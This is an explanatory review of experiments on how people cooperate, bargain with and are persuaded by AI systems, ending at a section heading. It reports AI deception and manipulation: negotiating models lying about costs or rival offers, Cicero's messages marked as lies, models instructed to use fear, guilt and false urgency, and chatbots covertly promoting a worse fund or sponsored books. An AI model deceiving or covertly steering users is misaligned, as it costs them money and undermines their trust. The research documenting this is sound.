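The worst outcome of a crash was losing a bonus of up to $1.50. "Physical" here meant that people watched real small robots on a screen, so the experiment is weak evidence about physical danger. Shirado and colleagues note that people driving real cars might be more cautious. The automation followed a fixed rule about distance and could not learn, talk or pursue a goal. The players were strangers from one country who played ten short rounds together.

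These limits make it pointless to apply the 18 points to a language model that gives advice. But the experiment undermines a common way of reasoning from games, which is to list the differences between the game and the assistant and adjust for each in turn. That works only if the effect of each difference does not depend on the others. The people, AI system, outcome, setting and duration all differ between a cooking game and an assistant. Testing even two versions of each would require 32 combinations, and 960 people with 15 pairs per combination.

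### Does it matter that the partner is an AI?

Researchers can also change whether people believe they are playing with a person or a machine. Earlier experiments often found that people cooperate less with machines, which some researchers call the "machine penalty". Two experiments from 2026 found no such penalty under the conditions they tested, but their results seem to conflict on whether people treat an AI partner the same way as a human one.

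Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) used a public goods game in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*. Four players each receive 100 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared account. The experimenters multiply the total by 1.5 and divide it equally among the players. Each token contributed earns the group 1.5 tokens but returns only 0.375 to the person who gave it, so the group earns the most if everyone gives everything, while each player earns the most by giving nothing.

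The final sample was 236 people from Prolific. Each group had three people and one program, which the researchers introduced as either a human or an AI. The program always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Players could not talk, and after each of the ten rounds they saw only the group's total and their own earnings.

The label made almost no difference. People gave an estimated 0.4 tokens less when the program was called an AI, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. The researchers treated any difference under 5 tokens as negligible, but they did not set that threshold in their registered plan. Their model controls for what everyone gave in the previous round, so the estimate leaves out any effect the label had through earlier contributions. The total effect could therefore be somewhat larger than the interval suggests,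 although the groups' plotted averages also differed by only a few tokens.

Past behaviour predicted giving much better. A person gave about 0.14 tokens more for each extra token that the others had given on average in the previous round, and 0.28 more for each extra token they had given themselves. People responded to others' giving in nearly the same way under both labels.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used a two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, each got 30 points, and if both defected, each got 17. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. Participants played seven matches, each with a new partner or a fresh copy of the AI. After every round there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so a match was expected to last five rounds. Each player saw exactly what the other had done.

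The 234 participants came from two British university laboratories. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and participants knew whether their partner was an AI.

| Partner | Chat | Participants | Share of rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 54 | 49% |
| AI | Before each match | 72 | 84% |
| AI | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

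A single conversation before the match produced nearly all of the effect. With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with a human, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The difference shrank to 3 points in the last three matches.

The larger contrast was in how people cooperated. The researchers estimated what share of participants followed each of six rules. With a human partner, the most common rule was tit-for-tat (copying the partner's previous move), which an estimated 40 per cent of people followed, compared with none with the AI. With the AI, the most common rule was to always cooperate, which an estimated 40 per cent followed, compared with 15 per cent with a human.

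The most common rules were to reciprocate with humans and to cooperate unconditionally with AI, but not everyone followed them. By the same estimates, more than half of those who chatted with the AI before every round followed a rule that depended on past moves. The difference in unconditional cooperation also fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.062).

The rules are hard to tell apart because most of them lead to the same moves until somebody defects. The AI nearly always began by cooperating and rarely defected first. With chat before every round, only 16 per cent of rounds with the AI came after a defection in the same match, compared with 28.5 per cent with a human. Many people who seemed to cooperate unconditionally may never have had a reason to retaliate.

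Changing the timing of the chat also changed the rules people followed. When people talked to the AI only before a match, an estimated 14 per cent cooperated unconditionally, about the same as with a human partner. The most common rule, at 56 per cent, was to cooperate until the partner defected and then never again. Total cooperation was almost identical under the two chat schedules, so this difference would not have been visible from the score alone either.

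### Communication, feedback or group size?

In these experiments, the presence of an AI did not reduce cooperation in groups that could not chat or in pairs that could. The experiments differ on whether people responded to an AI's behaviour as they did to a human's. Chat is an obvious possible explanation for this difference, since only the prisoner's dilemma allowed it.

Testing whether chat explains the AI's lead in cooperation requires comparing AI and human partners both with and without chat, but Anwar and Georgalos had no human pairs without chat. If such pairs cooperated in about 41 per cent of rounds, the AI would lead by the same 8 points with or without chat, and chat would not explain the lead. If they cooperated in 60 per cent, the AI would trail by 11 points without chat, and chat would have turned that deficit into a lead. An earlier experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian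 Fehrler found 26 per cent cooperation among human pairs without chat, but its software randomly reversed one choice in ten, which makes cooperation riskier, so that figure can't replace the missing one. Explaining the difference in rules would also require human pairs without chat.

The case for feedback is stronger. Players in the public goods game saw only a total, so they couldn't copy the AI's last move. They didn't respond detectably even to what the program did. A program that gave 100 tokens instead of nothing would raise the average contribution of a person's three partners by 33 tokens. At 0.14 tokens for each token of that increase, the person's own giving should change by less than 5 tokens. If people barely reacted to whether the fourth player gave everything or nothing, the fact that they didn't react to its label is not strong evidence that they regard AIs and humans alike.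 Mutzner and colleagues make a similar point and limit their conclusion to groups in which nobody can see individual contributions.

Group size could matter by itself. A player who gives less to punish the AI also punishes two people. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that a human majority may protect cooperation, and cite an experiment by Kinga Makovi and colleagues in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. Group size also affects feedback, because in a group of two, each player can subtract their own contribution from the total to learn what the other gave.

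Apart from these three features, the experiments also differ in what they changed. The public goods experiment changed the label while keeping the program's behaviour the same, whereas the prisoner's dilemma experiment changed the actual partner, and GPT-5.2 cooperated more reliably than people did. Participants may have dropped tit-for-tat because their partner gave them little to retaliate against, and might have done the same with an equally reliable human. The human pairs also played in a different laboratory from the people who chatted with the AI, and had 40 seconds to chat before each round instead of 120.

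Feedback is therefore the best-supported explanation, but neither experiment varied it. A direct test would keep the four-player game and show individual contributions to half the groups. Feedback would be the reason if those groups punished a free-rider labelled as an AI more or less than an identical one labelled as human, while groups that saw only totals treated the two the same. Adding chat to half the groups of each kind would show whether the effect of chat depends on what players can see.

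## Negotiation, where interests conflict

Negotiators' interests partly conflict. Both gain from a deal, but a better price for one is a worse price for the other. They therefore keep some information private, such as the lowest price a seller would take for a house, whereas a cook who wants the onions has no reason to hide it from a partner who shares the score. Negotiators also try to influence each other mainly with words. People who chatted during the prisoner's dilemma could do that too, but they already knew each other's payoffs.

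Bargaining experiments therefore show what happens when people have a reason to resist influence, and they often measure the result in money.

### Ten thousand dollars to divide

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, use the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller values it at $225,000 and the buyer at $235,000, and neither knows the other's figure. These are their reservation prices, the worst price at which each would still rather deal than walk away. Any price in between leaves both better off, so the range of possible agreement runs from $225,000 to $235,000. What each side gains compared with walking away is its surplus:

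*seller's surplus = price − 225,000*

*buyer's surplus = 235,000 − price*

The buyer's and seller's gains always add up to $10,000. At a price of $230,000, each side gains $5,000. Suppose the buyer then mentions a similar house nearby that is going for less, and the price falls to $227,000. The buyer now gains $8,000 and the seller $2,000. The seller still signs because $227,000 is better than walking away. A researcher who recorded only the total gain would see no change.

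A seller's reservation price depends on their alternatives. A seller with a firm offer of $228,000 from another buyer has no reason to take less, which makes it tempting to invent such an offer.

Negotiators can sometimes also increase the total gain. If moving out a month early costs the seller $1,000 but is worth $3,000 to the buyer, including it in the deal raises the total gain to $12,000. At a price of $232,000, each side then gains $6,000. A negotiator can use influence to find such trades, to take a larger share, or both.

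In earlier recorded negotiations, people typically settled on $230,000, the midpoint. Shah and colleagues had four small OpenAI models bargain with copies of themselves, and their typical prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500. Some of the model sellers revealed their reservation price early, against instructions. Larger models may do better, but these would have been poor substitutes for people in a study of bargaining.

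### How much of Cicero's success was persuasion?

The best-known AI negotiator before today's assistants was Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for territories called supply centres. They make private deals before every turn, then all move at once, and the deals are not binding.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown et al., 2022) describes how Cicero combined planning with conversation. Cicero predicted everyone's moves from the board and its conversations, and chose a move for itself. It also considered which moves the player it was talking to might plausibly make, and picked the one that suited Cicero best. A language model then wrote a message that fitted both moves, and filters discarded messages that made no sense or revealed too much. Cicero was largely honest, because its messages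 reflected the move it planned at that moment.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know an AI was playing. Its mean score was 25.8 per cent, more than double its opponents' 12.4 per cent. The Washington Post called Cicero "adept at negotiation and trickery", but the score could equally have come from good planning.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of talks, and used software to find suggestions in the messages. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the other player made the suggested move and had not already planned it. The cooking-game studies had no such record of what people would have done anyway.

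In the 24 games of this study, people filled 69 of the 168 seats and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. Cicero won 20 games, but with that many seats it would have won about 14 by luck alone. The supply centres are better evidence of its skill. Cicero finished with more on average than people did in each of the seven positions, although the gap ranged from almost seven for Austria to almost nothing for Italy.

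An AI that is less persuasive than people per suggestion can still have more influence in total if it sends more messages. Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded 10.9 per cent of the time, while people's suggestions to each other succeeded 21.1 per cent of the time. Both made suggestions in about 8 per cent of their messages, but people received 6,960 messages from Cicero and only 2,276 from each other. These rates imply that Cicero changed roughly 60 of their moves and other people roughly 40.

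Cicero might also have been more persuasive in the original league, because the later players knew that they faced an AI and usually worked out which opponents it controlled. They marked 14.4 per cent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of other people's. The software found fewer broken promises from Cicero, but this is weak evidence because only about half of the broken promises it flagged were real. People also lied to Cicero more than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of 3.7 per cent for lies to Cicero and 0.6 per cent for lies to people, but they divided both counts by all the messages people sent. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of player gives about 5 and 2 per cent, a smaller relative difference.

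Another test used only copies of Cicero, and in each of 180 games three copies could send messages and four could not. Copies that sent messages about moves gained 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages from old games, a difference within the margin of error. By comparison, copies playing France gained 2.8 more centres than copies playing Russia. So talking added little to Cicero's score against itself, and planning probably explains most of its success against people too. Randomly silencing Cicero in games with people would test this more directly.

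### Similar totals from different conduct

A total can also hide differences between people and AI systems when every player is trying to make money. For *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a trading game for groups of three. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. Players take turns proposing swaps, nine in all, and the other two can accept or refuse each one.

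The researchers recruited 216 people through Prolific. Each played two games and received $4 plus whatever they gained in one of them, for an average of $12.24. They then replayed the same starting positions with groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent starts with every possible value for the other players' chips and rules out those that conflict with the players' actions. For example, if a player refuses to give up one blue chip for one green chip, the agent infers that blue is worth at least 50 cents to that player. The agent then proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself.

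The table compares each group's total gain with the most its members could have gained if they had known all the values and nobody had ended up worse off. The figures for people and GPT-4o come from the version with three colours.

| Players | Share of possible gain | Typical offer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | About as many chips as they asked for |
| GPT-4o | 62% | Often more chips than it asked for, which other copies usually accepted |
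| Bayesian agents | 74–80% across versions | Fewer chips than they asked for, which others often refused |

People and GPT-4o gained almost the same amount in total, but in different ways. People seemed to follow a fairness norm of one chip for one chip, even though they were anonymous and had no reputation to protect. GPT-4o made cautious, generous offers and accepted most of those it received. It often traded chips early and then lacked them when a better offer came. Another 2024 model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also tended to be generous, but gained much less.

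Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to its owner and 90 cents to another player, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to each of them. If they swap the blue chip for one green chip, the owner gains 30 cents and the other player gains 40. If the other player gives two green chips instead, the owner gains 80 cents and the other player loses 10. Both swaps add 70 cents to the players' combined total, so the total doesn't show whether one of them lost money.

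The similar totals also depended on who played with whom. Every group contained only one kind of player, so no person traded with an AI. GPT-4o lost little overall by being generous, because its partners were generous too. Against a Bayesian agent, it might have given away much of its gain. Qian and colleagues warn that people who recognise a generous AI may start to exploit it.

Studies of the cooking game that report only a joint score have the same weakness. Two AI partners could earn equal scores even if one of them left the person to do most of the work or give way at every doorway.

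### When people bargain with an AI

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students bargained directly with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. The students had an incentive to try, since they received course credit and feedback on their performance and could win money in a lottery.

In one exercise, students sold a property to GPT-5, and price was the only issue. In the 68 sessions analysed, students took 39.7 per cent of the surplus on average and GPT-5 took 60.3. In the house sale above, that would mean a price of about $228,970 instead of $230,000. But the students were always the sellers and the study had no human buyers for comparison, so some of GPT-5's lead could have come from its role as the buyer, for instance if the scenario made buying easier than selling.

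The second exercise was a negotiation over a job offer with several issues, and the researchers randomly assigned students to be recruiter or candidate. Across 40 sessions, the students took 53.8 per cent, a lead small enough to be due to chance. They had just received extra coaching on trading one issue for another, so it is unclear whether the coaching, the extra issues or the balanced roles closed the gap.

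Incentives differ considerably between bargaining studies. *From Overload to Convergence* (2026) offered tenants a bonus of up to $30 for bargaining with an AI landlord over as many as seven issues. Everyone completed four negotiations without a visual aid and then four with it, so practice could explain some of any improvement. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), pairs of people bargained for a bonus of up to $3 each and were told that they were not competing with each other for it. That may have made them more accommodating than people who must divide a fixed sum.

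People may also bargain differently because they believe the other side is an AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested this by labelling some players as AI, although all were human. Groups of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Players saw their opponents' labels but not their own. One randomly chosen round paid a bonus of up to £3.06.

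The final sample was 2,234 people. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned 72.5 pence a round, about 18 per cent less than the 87.9 pence earned by those labelled as human. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players left "AI" opponents out of agreements slightly more often, but about 71 per cent of the earnings gap came from worse terms in agreements that included them. Telling people that the AI was acting for a human made no clear difference.

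Mutzner and Yasseri had found that the label had almost no effect in the public goods game. Players there could not give less to the AI without giving less to everyone, whereas a bargaining offer sets an amount for each player. The new result is consistent with people treating an AI worse when they can single it out, but the games differ in other ways too, so this comparison cannot prove it. About three in ten of those who joined a group are also missing from the analysis. If players who kept getting poor offers were more likely to leave, the true gap could be larger.

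### Advice or delegation

An AI can also help a person negotiate. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, returned to the chip game with 243 people and an assistant based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help. An advisor suggested a move, a coach commented on the person's own plan, and a delegate made the move without asking. People could ignore the help on any turn.

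The advisor was the most popular, with 44 per cent choosing it for future games and 19 per cent choosing the delegate. But only access to the delegate seemed to raise a group's total gain, by 8.4 percentage points of the maximum. This increase is uncertain because the p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after correction for three comparisons, and the groups without AI came from an earlier study.

The researchers suggest that people changed or ignored good advice. In games with the advisor, accepted trades that began with the AI's help created about a fifth more joint gain than trades people proposed alone. But people chose when to use the help, so they may have used it on turns with more to gain. Time pressure could also have contributed, because the AI took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, leaving people less time to consider its advice.

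If the filter explanation is right, an experiment on advice would understate how much the same AI could change a person's outcomes by acting directly, because a delegate does not have to persuade the person it works for.

### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic had AI agents trade people's real belongings on their behalf, and it published the results in April 2026 as *Project Deal*. Sixty-nine employees in its San Francisco office volunteered. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and how they wanted to negotiate. Each person's agent then listed items, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without consulting them again. Each agent had $100 to spend, and participants later received a gift card for that amount, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

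The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. Opus 4.5 was then Anthropic's frontier model, and Haiku 4.5 was its smallest.

| Market | Each person's agent | Did people exchange the goods? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Opus | Yes |
| B | Opus or Haiku, at random | No |
| C | Opus or Haiku, at random | No |
| D | Opus | No |

In market A, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. People then brought in the goods and swapped them. One man's agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

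Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. Anthropic compared sales of the same item across the four markets and estimated that Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each gap was roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The estimates could be somewhat too high, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better opportunities.

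In market A, people made an average of 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, having Haiku instead of Opus would cost someone about $14. Haiku's users also completed about two fewer deals each, so they missed whatever they would have gained from those.

People did not seem to notice the difference between the agents. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. One reason is that both sides can accept a range of prices. If a seller would take $10 for a lamp and a buyer would pay $25, then $15 and $18 both look reasonable, and neither person can tell what a better agent would have got.

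An average fairness rating of 4 also does not mean that each deal was fair, because deals that are unfair in opposite directions cancel out. If one end of the scale meant that the deal favored the buyer and the other that it favored the seller, an agent that did well at both buying and selling would still average about 4.

Another question, which did not have this problem, asked participants to rank their overall results from the four markets. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, but participants may have noticed a difference that the survey was too small to confirm.

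The model apparently mattered more than people's instructions. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not pay less or sell more often. Their items sold for about $6 more, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. The evidence about models is stronger because Anthropic assigned them at random, whereas people chose their own instructions.

The goods were real, but only the trades in market A were carried out, and everyone in that market had Opus. The price gaps come from trades that never took place, and the Haiku deals that participants rated were only proposed. Participants did not know which market was real when they answered the survey, so they had some reason to take all four seriously. But they might have felt differently after living with a bad deal or hearing what a colleague got for a similar item.

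The participants were also unusual. They worked for an AI company, had volunteered to let an AI trade for them and were dealing with colleagues. One asked his agent to be nice and not to haggle. Agents acting for professional dealers might push much harder, which could make the gap between models larger or smaller.

Project Deal is also not evidence that Claude can change people's minds, because the agents bargained with each other and talked to the people they represented only in the interview beforehand. The $2.68 measures how much a stronger agent changed what someone received. To learn whether an AI can change what people want to buy, researchers have to let it talk to those people, as in experiments where a chatbot covertly steers shoppers.

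### Which findings depend on a conflict

Some findings from cooperative games recur in bargaining. Cicero did well without being especially persuasive, just as an AI cook can score highly while ignoring its partner. People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways when bargaining, and the totals hid that difference, just as the cooking game's score did not reflect people's growing share of deliveries. In both settings, an AI can change what happens to a person without persuading them, for example by blocking access to the onions or trading on their behalf.

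Language models are also unreliable stand-ins for people in both settings. They exaggerated the steering agent's gains in the kitchen and settled on different prices than people did in the house sale. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) reports mixed evidence on whether people respond to AI negotiators as they do to human ones. It suggests running many negotiations between AI agents and using smaller samples with people to correct the results.

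Other findings require a conflict of interest. One player can gain at another's expense only if they have separate payoffs, so a game with a shared score cannot reproduce the price gaps in Project Deal or GPT-5's larger share of the property sale. It is less clear whether the penalty for being labelled as AI depends on a conflict of interest. The public goods game also had one but showed almost no penalty, so a conflict alone does not seem to be enough to produce it.

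Lying for gain also requires a conflict of interests. Zhu, Cui and colleagues had models negotiate with each other and found that lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate, as judged by another language model, was 23 per cent in negotiations over several issues and 50 per cent in those over price alone. The researchers suggest that claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check when price is the only topic, so conflict may not be the only reason for the difference.

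An AI cook that misled its partner about the onions would usually lower its own score. Consistent honesty in the game is therefore very little evidence of how honest the same system would be when it, or the company behind it, stood to gain from what a user believed.

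## Conversation experiments about money, health and politics

In 2026 several research teams built a conflict of interest into experiments with ordinary language models. They gave a model a hidden goal, had people consult it about money, health, politics or shopping, and randomly assigned each person a goal or version of the model. Like the game, these experiments can isolate causes, but they replace its silent program with the kind of system people use in daily life.

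### One model, three subjects, three countries

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each person dealt with one subject:

- public policy: whether to support a proposal, such as letting US police use live facial recognition;
- finance: how to divide an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one;
- health: which of two food supplements to prefer, where one worked better and the other had fewer known drawbacks.

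Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then gave their view again. About a third talked to a version of the model that the researchers had told to argue for one side and to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a version that was also told to argue for one side, but with no instruction to manipulate and with instructions not to deceive people or invent facts. Conversations in both groups lasted at least five exchanges. The remaining third read six cards that favoured one side. The study therefore compares an AI with other one-sided material, and it had no group that received balanced information or no information.

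Everyone then made small choices. In the policy studies, people could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could ask to see an adviser and risk an extra bonus, $1 in the US, on the split they had chosen. In the health studies, they could consult an adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply of the supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, but participants believed the money was at stake when they chose.

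### What an odds ratio of 4.76 means

The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. One outcome was a strengthened view, which meant moving at least halfway from the starting point to the end of the scale that the AI or the cards favoured. The researchers counted this only among people who were neutral or already leaned that way. In finance, it happened to 316 of 644 people with the manipulative version and 99 of 588 with the cards:

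*odds with the AI = 316 ÷ 328 = 0.9634*

*odds with the cards = 99 ÷ 489 = 0.2025*

*odds ratio = 0.9634 ÷ 0.2025 = 4.76*

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The shares of people who changed were 49 and 17 per cent, so just under three times as many did in one group as in the other. The odds ratio of 4.76 is higher because an odds ratio is close to the ratio of the shares only when an outcome is rare.

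The table shows both belief outcomes for the manipulative version. "Changed sides" covers people who started out leaning the other way.

| Subject | Strengthened: cards | Strengthened: AI | Odds ratio | Changed sides: cards | Changed sides: AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 47% | 56% | 1.46 | 31% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Finance | 17% | 49% | 4.76 | 35% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Health | 58% | 59% | 1.04 | 46% | 55% | 1.42 |

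People's choices about money changed less than their beliefs. In finance, 62 per cent of people who had talked to the manipulative version risked their extra bonus, compared with 52 per cent of people who had read cards. For donations the figures were 15 and 12 per cent, and for supplement trials 11 and 10 per cent. Both of those differences could be due to chance.

The AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, as measured by odds ratios. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results in any one of the three subjects do not strongly predict results in the others. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026) draws the same conclusion and cautions that behaviour in a controlled lab setting does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

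### Strong cards and dull conversations

Much of the gap between finance and health comes from the cards. The AI strengthened people's views slightly more often in health than in finance, but the health cards did so more than three times as often as the finance cards. If the finance cards had worked as well as the health cards, the odds ratio in finance would have been about 0.7, and the AI would have looked less effective than cards with a few paragraphs of text. Akbulut and colleagues point out this problem. The health cards were presented as reviews from a focus group, which may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions in finance or the summaries of search results in policy.

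The cards do not fully explain the difference between subjects, because the AI itself changed more minds in finance (65 per cent) than in health (55 per cent) among people who started on the other side. But the model may also have been worse at discussing health. On a five-point scale, people rated the manipulative version's helpfulness at 3.16 in health, 4.06 in finance and 4.24 in policy, and they found both versions more repetitive in health. The researchers suspect that the model's built-in safeguards on health made it keep closely to its instructions. In health, the version with only a goal strengthened 50 per cent of views, compared with 58 per cent for the cards. The study therefore can't show that people are harder to influence about health, because the model's behaviour and the comparison material changed along with the subject.

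The study also tested only one model. Its results show that the size of an effect can differ greatly between topics, but not whether the models that are most persuasive about money are also the most persuasive about health. A developer choosing between models would want to know this, and finding out would require testing several models on both topics.

### Three times the manipulation, similar results

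Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by counting eight kinds of manipulative cue, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. They used another language model to look for these cues in the policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the version given only a goal.

Despite that difference, the two versions had almost the same effect on people:

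| Outcome in the policy studies | Told to manipulate | Given only a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative cue | 30.3% | 8.8% |
| View strengthened | 56% | 55% |
| Changed sides | 49% | 46% |
| Signed the petition | 40% | 39% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% |

Across all three subjects, the two versions differed significantly in only 3 of 12 comparisons, all of them about beliefs. Cutting the rate of manipulative replies by two-thirds might therefore have little effect on people's final opinions. The cut would still be worth making if, as these researchers believe, manipulation does harm even when it fails.

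A rate per reply also understates how many people see a cue. In a conversation with five replies, if each reply independently had an 8.8 per cent chance of containing a cue, 37 per cent of people would see at least one. If the chance were 30.3 per cent, 84 per cent of people would. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both figures, but estimating exposure still requires the share of people who see a cue.

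People were less likely to move towards the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and their beliefs changed more when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear mainly when someone was already resisting. The counts of these tactics are also uncertain in difficult cases. The language model that did the counting was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of a set chosen to be hard.

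The researchers also ran the test with language models playing the participants. Cue rates roughly doubled, to 64.5 and 22.3 per cent. The researchers attribute this to differences in how simulated people converse, but they were also free to prompt the model more aggressively because no real person would read the replies. Whatever the cause, the simulated rates would have been a poor estimate of the rates human participants encountered.

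### What differed between countries

The UK and the US differed significantly in only 5 of 12 comparisons, while India differed significantly from one or the other in 22 of 24. For example, Indian participants were more willing to sign up or pay in the policy and health studies, even though their views strengthened less often.

These tests pool everyone in a country, including the people who only read cards, so they compare how often an outcome occurred rather than how much the AI changed it. Suppose 30 per cent of card readers and 40 per cent of AI users sign a petition in one country, and 50 and 60 per cent do in another. The AI adds 10 points in both countries, but a pooled test would show a difference between them. The materials also varied, with Indian participants discussing farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the rights of gig workers, and Americans discussing public broadcasting,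 Medicaid and facial recognition. The 22 results therefore don't establish that Indians were easier or harder for the AI to influence, but they are a good reason to repeat a study in each country where people will use a system.

### Two funds that track the same index

None of the questions in the Gemini studies had a right answer, so a changed mind was not clearly a mistake. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, set a problem that did have one. Investors first chose how many tokens to invest in each of six periods, and then picked one of two funds that followed the same made-up index. Fund A charged 2 tokens per purchase and took 9 per cent of the final value. Fund B charged 6 tokens and took 3 per cent. The payout is:

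*(tokens invested per period − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index*

Index growth is the same for both funds, so only the fees matter. For someone investing 100 tokens, fund A leaves 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 after fees and fund B leaves 94 × 0.97 = 91.2, so B is better. For someone investing 45, A is better, leaving 39.1 compared with 37.8. A is the better choice for investments of up to 66 tokens, and B for 67 or more.

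A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini promoted one of the funds, chosen at random, without telling the investor that it had been instructed to. Other investors got advice from a person, who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the promoted fund. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund.

| Source of advice | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
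| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7 per cent chose the better fund. The same chatbot could therefore prevent mistakes or cause them, depending on its instructions. The most reliable estimate of its influence is the 53-point gap between the two figures in the chatbot's row, because the fund it promoted was chosen at random. Comparisons between rows, or with the group that had no advice, are a little less reliable because Greubel and colleagues ran those groups on different days.

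Being able to choose well alone gave people limited protection against bad advice. Among investors who put in at least 67 tokens, 88 per cent chose the better fund without advice, but only 48 per cent did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Some of the 88 per cent may have just preferred the fund with the lower percentage fee, which happened to be the better one for them, and it may be easy to talk people out of that preference.

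The stakes were tiny. The index grew by an average of 18 per cent per period, and 400 tokens were worth £1. Picking the wrong fund cost someone investing 100 tokens an average of about 22 tokens, or 6 pence, and the average loss was at most about 9 pence whatever the amount invested. Most investors sent the chatbot one message. The experiment is strong evidence that people will accept an AI's answer to a fiddly calculation when a mistake costs pennies. It is much weaker evidence that they would do so with a pension, because researchers disagree about how well behaviour at low stakes predicts behaviour at high stakes.

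### Shopping for an e-book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US each choose one book, which they expected to keep, from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading language models.

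Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no bias score zero. The table shows the average across all participants.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
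| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Giving the chatbot a sales goal more than doubled that share, and the five models did not differ significantly. Only 22 per cent of people whose chatbot promoted books openly reported any bias, although those who did usually named the promoted books correctly. Hiding the goal made the chatbot harder to detect but also less persuasive.

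After choosing, people could swap their book for $1. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of genuine conviction, since people the chatbot had steered valued their books as much as anyone else did. But most people in every group preferred the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Many probably didn't much want any particular book, which would make them easy to steer between titles. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had talked to a promoting chatbot. Participants were eventually paid the price of the book instead of receiving it, but neither they nor the researchers knew this when the choices were made.

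### Warnings that failed and one that worked

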